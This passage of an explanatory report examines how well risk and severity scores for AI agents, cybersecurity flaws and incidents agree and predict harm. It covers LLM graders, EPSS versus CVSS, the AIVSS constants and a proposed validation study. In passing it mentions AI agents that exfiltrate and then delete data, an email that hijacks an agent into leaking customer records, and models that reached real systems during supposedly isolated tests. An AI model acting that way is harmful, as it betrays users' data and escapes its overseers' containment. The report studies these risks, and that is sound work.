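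The models often described hazards plausibly but rated them badly. Their best accuracy on the integrity level was 53%, and their best macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common levels equally, was only 0.26. Misjudged controllability was a major cause of the errors. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the ratings worse. Among cases that needed level A, B or C, the models then assigned 41.0% to ordinary quality management, up from 14.9%. All the cases involved one type of fault, unintended drive force, so the models might do better or worse on others.

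Models can also rank cases much as people do while giving them different scores. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared how five models and 50 technology and security professionals rated 18 cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10. The models' average rating was 1.94 and the professionals' was 3.60. The correlation was 0.81, but correlation doesn't measure agreement. Two assessors' scores correlate perfectly even if one assessor always scores two points lower than the other.

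Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the study doesn't establish whose ratings were right. Some scenarios described good practice, such as regular penetration tests and a trained incident response team, so a low score may be reasonable. The professionals' ratings also varied widely, with a typical standard deviation of 2.4 points.

The results look better when the question is mostly factual. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a model to identify which reported incidents matched a specific question, such as whether an autonomous vehicle had been involved in an injury or property damage.

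| Topic | Average kappa, model and person | Average kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Only three or four people rated each topic, and they sorted incidents rather than grading their severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a model that grades severity on five levels for 13 kinds of harm. The page reports that the model's grades match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' grades match each other, but it gives no figures.

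Studies that give figures for severity are less encouraging. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues with two experts' verdicts on whether each was harmful. Raw agreement was between 78% and 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, much as in the invented example of 100 systems. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two models graded the severity of errors on a nine-level scale. Across 60,568 records, their weighted kappa was 0.29 with linear weights and 0.37 with squared ones.

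### What helps assessors agree

Concrete definitions help assessors agree. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three language models checked 1,200 medical responses for six kinds of risk. Alpha for severity ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 for the four kinds that the models could recognise from specific wording, such as a stated dose. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk drugs, which both require clinical judgement. The definitions may not explain the whole difference, because spotting a dose is also an easier task. Alpha for the composite score was 0.48, below the usual threshold for substantial agreement.

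Assessors also need a precise description of the case. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists' scores varied less after a meeting where they rewrote the possible failures as concrete scenarios. For an AI agent, "a customer's email makes the agent send out other customers' records" is easier to rate consistently than "the agent is compromised".

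Khastgir and colleagues gave safety experts explicit rules for rating severity and controllability. The ratings varied less, but they warn that experts will still interpret subjectively any point the rules leave open. They also cite a study of an accident classification method in which training improved reliability, but significant differences remained between experts and between the same expert's ratings at different times.

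Structured rounds of revision, as in the Delphi study of 272 experts, let assessors correct misunderstandings without deferring to a senior colleague in the room. Organisers should keep the first-round ratings and calculate kappa from those, because ratings are no longer independent once assessors have seen each other's answers. Averaging several assessors' ratings also reduces the effect of individual differences, but it can't make a very unreliable scale reliable. In the mental health study, averaging three experts' ratings for likelihood of harm raised the reliability only from 0.16 to 0.37.

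### Agreement on a wrong answer

Assessors can agree closely and all be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three language models grade the harm that AI agents did in 188 test episodes, on a scale from L0 to L6. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.91, far above most results for other severity scales. But all three models gave L4 to the few episodes that belonged at L6, the most severe level, which covers a series of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting it. Owiredu-Ashley found the error only because a separate program had graded the same episodes by applying the scale's definitions directly.

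People can share a bias too. Khastgir and colleagues note that car makers prefer lower integrity levels because these make development cheaper. Engineers under the same pressure could all rate controllability too favourably, and their kappa would still be high. Shared rules can also hide the problem, because a mistaken rule produces the same wrong rating every time.

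## Whether high scores go with real harm

When assessors share a mistake, only evidence from outside their own judgement can reveal it, and the most important evidence is what happens afterwards. Predictive validity is the degree to which higher scores go with more frequent or worse harm later. A car insurer can test its driver scores against thousands of claims a year, but AI has far fewer recorded outcomes, and those are hard to interpret.

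### Why outcomes can mislead

Serious harm is rare in any one organisation. If each of a company's 50 AI agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a serious incident, the company should expect one incident every 20 years. Five years without an incident would be weak evidence that its scores are right. Even if the true risk were three times as high, the company would have a 47% chance of going five years without an incident.

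High scores also lead people to prevent the harm. Suppose a company scores 1,000 agents and gives 100 of them a high score. The score is good because the high-scored agents are five times as likely as the others to start a harmful action. The company then gives those 100 agents extra safeguards that stop 90% of these actions.

| | High-scored agents (100) | Other agents (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions started in a year | 10 (10%) | 18 (2%) |
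| Actions the extra safeguards stop | 9 | 0 |
| Actions that do harm | 1 (1%) | 18 (2%) |

The high-scored agents now do harm half as often as the others. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the score was misleading. The first row still shows the true pattern, but the company can see that pattern only if it records near misses, harmful actions that a person or safeguard stopped in time.

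Unreported incidents can make a score seem to predict harm when it doesn't. Suppose high-scored and low-scored agents do harm equally often, but staff watch the high-scored ones more closely, and so report 60% of the incidents those agents cause and only 20% of those caused by low-scored agents. The records will then show three times as many incidents per high-scored agent as per low-scored agent.

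### Predicting attacks on software flaws

Computer security has much better outcome data. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular software flaw in the next 30 days, so its developers can check every forecast a month later. EPSS is a machine-learning model trained on past attacks, with inputs that include the flaw's age, the vendor, public attack code and online mentions.

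They compare scoring systems by choosing a cut-off and supposing that an organisation fixes every flaw above it. The comparison uses these measures:

- Effort is the share of all flaws that the organisation would fix.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it would fix.
- Efficiency is the share of its fixes that go to exploited flaws.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced the system, notes that coverage and efficiency are what statisticians call recall and precision. An organisation can get perfect coverage by fixing every vulnerability, so coverage means little unless effort or efficiency is considered alongside it.

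Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, compared EPSS with CVSS on about 239,000 flaws, using evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 flaws a month. *Empirical Foundation Model Benchmarks*, a page from Empirical Security, the company that now runs the EPSS model, gives newer CVSS figures for January to May 2026.

| Flaws the organisation fixes | Period | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
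|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Highest EPSS scores, for about the same coverage | 2025 | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 2026 | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| CVSS score of 9 or more | 2026 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

In the 2025 comparison, the CVSS rule would have required fixing about 121,000 flaws and the EPSS rule about 14,000, for nearly the same protection.

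CVSS still does better than chance. In 2026, 50.5% of flaws scored 7 or more. Fixing that many at random would cover about 50.5% of the exploited flaws, and fixing the ones scored 7 or more covered about 1.5 times as many. A cut-off of 9 did 2.8 times as well as chance. Higher CVSS scores therefore go with more attacks, although FIRST designed the base score to measure severity. By the same calculation, EPSS did about 12 times as well as chance in 2025.

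Version 5 of EPSS, the latest, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The announcement gives no figure for CVSS on this measure.

All of these figures come from people who build EPSS or sell related products. An independent test was less favourable. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. Fewer than 20% of those that CISA later added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS before they were added. The exploited flaws tended to have high CVSS scores.

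A cut-off of 0.5 is a harsh test, though. Attackers exploit only a few per cent of flaws, so a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation deserves attention. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), an older version of EPSS covered 69.9% of exploited flaws with a cut-off of 0.037, while a CVSS cut-off that required the same effort covered 33.5%. CVSS's high scores for the exploited flaws are also less impressive because it gives about half of all flaws a score of 7 or more.

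Some forecasts also arrive too late, which is a more serious problem. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites another finding from the Microsoft study, that more than 22% of the exploited flaws had no EPSS score before attackers used them.

EPSS also predicts attacks but not how much harm they do. Hellsten and colleagues compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and the systems gave very different scores. EPSS gives very low scores to flaws in substation equipment because criminals can't easily make money from them. Those low probabilities may be correct, since such attacks are rare, but an organisation that ranked flaws by EPSS alone would put its substations near the bottom of the list.

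Assessors who want to use EPSS for a likelihood rating must also match the period. Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day probability, p, to a yearly one:

Yearly probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365 ÷ 30)

A 1% chance over 30 days becomes about 11.5% over a year if the chance stays constant. However, EPSS updates its scores daily because the chance changes.

### What incident databases leave out

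AI has no equivalent of the monthly attack data. The closest source is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports submitted by the public and specialists. The MIT AI Incident Tracker bases its severity grades on these reports.

Reporting is voluntary, and the reports vary in quality and detail. The tracker's developers warn of sampling bias and recommend treating trends as indicative until other analysis confirms them. They grade individual incidents, so they leave out harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. The lowest grade, Negligible, also includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a near miss that could have killed someone may get the same grade as a trivial fault.

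The database also doesn't count the systems that ran without trouble. If reports about hiring software double, the software may have become more dangerous, twice as many companies may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it. Without knowing how many systems are in use, nobody can turn a number of reports into a probability.

The likelihood ratings in CORTEX come from counts of reports. Muhammad and colleagues gave discriminatory outcomes, with 57 reports, a likelihood of 5, and feedback loops, with 3 reports, a likelihood of 0. In a feedback loop, a system reinforces its own effects, for example by pushing users towards more extreme views. This harm builds up gradually, so the low count may mean only that it rarely produces a single event someone can report.

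The published counts also add up to only 624, although the researchers report sorting more than 1,200 incidents.

Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents are underreported and that the data are biased by region and sector. Real incidents are still a better starting point than guesswork, and they show that these failures happen, but they can't also test a score that was built from them. CORTEX rates common failures as highly likely because the researchers designed it to. Comparing its impact ratings with the MIT tracker's severity grades would also be partly circular, because the researchers used the tracker to adjust those ratings.

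IronMiner is Lockheed Martin's commercial score for software flaws. Hellsten and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report that it correctly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in CISA's catalogue. Its designers trained it to predict which flaws appear in that catalogue, so the result is convincing only if they kept the tested flaws out of the training data.

Muhammad and colleagues could run a fairer test by splitting the incidents by date. They could set the likelihood ratings using reports up to the end of 2023, then check whether the ratings predict which failures people reported most in 2024 and 2025. This would show whether reporting patterns persist, but it wouldn't test the five modifiers, because they add the same amount to every failure of a given system. Testing them would require outcomes from many different systems.

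### Scoring incidents after the fact

Designers can also check whether a finished scheme gives high scores to past incidents. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, can distort the results. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had reached real systems during security tests because an environment thought to be isolated was not. An assessor who has read that report would find it hard to rate the isolation as the testers would have rated it beforehand.

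Hindsight also affects the description of the case. An incident report concentrates on the weakness that turned out to matter and omits dozens of others that looked just as worrying at the time. Asking assessors to ignore the outcome doesn't solve this, because the report still draws their attention to that weakness. Assessors need documents written before the incident, such as the system's design and its original safety assessment.

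A test that uses only incidents can measure coverage but not efficiency, so a scheme that rated every system Critical would pass. Assessors also need to score similar systems that had no incident, without knowing which systems had one.

### Expert opinion and the AIVSS constants

Most AI scoring schemes have not been tested against incidents. MATRA's case study shows that a developer can use the method and that the score falls as safeguards are added, but it doesn't measure whether fewer records leak. The CORTEX simulation varied the formula's inputs and included no outcomes.

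AIVSS relies on expert opinion. In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to the project to rank the ten core risks of AI agents by severity. It describes the results as "an external validation signal", but a survey of the project's own contributors is not really external. Their answers also differed considerably from the formula's scores for the ten worked cases.

| Risk | Contributors' ranking | AIVSS score | Rank by score |
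|---|---|---|---|
| Access control violation | Highest | 9.7 | Joint 3rd |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | Close behind | 9.2 | 7th |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Close behind | 7.1 | 10th |
| Cascading failures | Among the lowest | 9.4 | 5th |

OWASP describes the survey results in broad groups. If the risks within each group count as tied, the rank correlation between the survey and the scores is about 0.03, so the two are practically unrelated. Some disagreement is expected, because each score covers one invented scenario while the contributors ranked whole categories of risk. But the survey doesn't support the formula. The survey also conflicts with another part of the same document, which lists the ten risks "in descending order of expert-assessed severity" and puts goal manipulation last.

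OWASP is more careful about the mitigation factor for strong safeguards, acknowledging that the value of 0.67 is provisional and needs calibration. Until it is calibrated, a company that uses AIVSS to approve releases is relying on a guess that can lower a score from Critical to Medium.

Calibrating the factor will be difficult because an AIVSS score is not a probability. Knowing that safeguards prevent 80% of incidents, for example, isn't enough to set it. Researchers would have to compare groups of agents. Suppose agents that score 9 before mitigation and have strong safeguards do harm as often as unprotected agents that score 6. Their factor should then be 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. If they do harm only as often as unprotected agents that score 4, it should be 0.44. Voluntary reports could bias this comparison, since organisations may be more willing to report safeguards that worked than ones that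 failed.

### A study that could test a composite score

A group of companies, an insurer or a regulator could properly test whether a composite score predicts harm better than a simple matrix of likelihood and severity. AI agents would suit such a test because they are numerous and produce detailed logs. If the composite score doesn't predict harm better, the extra factors aren't worth the assessors' time.

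Before the study begins, the researchers should publish the version of the scheme, its weights and the planned analysis. Assessors then score each agent before it is deployed, with its planned safeguards in place. Two groups work from the same documents. One uses the composite scheme and the other uses the two-factor matrix, so that neither score influences the other. The researchers keep the scores sealed for a year.

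The companies keep managing risk in their usual way and don't see the study's scores. If they did, they would add safeguards to the high-scoring agents, which would hide the pattern the study is meant to detect. If an assessor finds an urgent danger, though, the researchers should warn the company and analyse that agent separately.

The main outcome is whether an agent starts a harmful action during the year, even if someone stops it. Every agent needs the same logging and random log checks, because closer monitoring of some agents would uncover more of their near misses. A separate panel that doesn't know the scores decides what counts as a harmful action and how bad the result was or could have been. If a company replaces an agent's underlying model, the follow-up for that agent should end, because the score was for a different system.

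Because the main outcome includes near misses, in which people stopped the harmful action, it can't show whether the composite score is right about the intervention window. The researchers need a second analysis to test whether people stop a smaller share of harmful actions by agents with worse intervention ratings. They could add planted test actions to get enough cases.

#### How many agents the study needs

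The researchers can summarise each method with one number, the chance that a randomly chosen agent with a harmful action had a higher score than a randomly chosen agent without one. Ties count as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Suppose the two-factor matrix achieves 0.70 and the researchers want to detect a composite score that achieves 0.80. The number of agents with a harmful action that they need is roughly:

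Agents with a harmful action = 7.85 × V ÷ D²

D is the difference between the two methods, here 0.10. The constant 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. V reflects how much the measured difference would vary by chance. The standard Hanley–McNeil formula gives a V of about 0.081 if the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5. The study therefore needs about 64 agents that take a harmful action. If 5% of agents start a harmful action each year, the study must follow about 1,300 agents for a year.

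| Outcome | Assumed yearly rate | Agents needed to detect 0.80 against 0.70 | Agents needed to detect 0.75 against 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful action, including near misses | 5% | 1,300 | 5,400 |
| Serious harm only | 0.5% | 12,500 | 53,000 |

Nobody knows the real rates, so the researchers should measure them in a pilot study first. If near misses are ten times as common as serious harm, as the table assumes, including them cuts the required sample by about 90%. A small improvement over the simple matrix would still be hard to detect.

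These figures are for independent agents, but agents at the same company share staff, safeguards and often an underlying model. If each company had ten agents, and outcomes for agents at the same company had a correlation of 0.05, the smallest study in the table would need about 1,850 agents from 185 companies.

Scoring them all twice would be expensive. The researchers could instead store a full description of every agent at the start and wait a year before scoring any. Assessors would then score only the agents that had started a harmful action and four times as many that hadn't, mixed together and without knowing the outcomes. Without the adjustment for shared companies, this design needs descriptions of about 1,400 agents but scores for only 350. The researchers would have to leave out incidents that had been in the news, because the assessors might recognise the agent.
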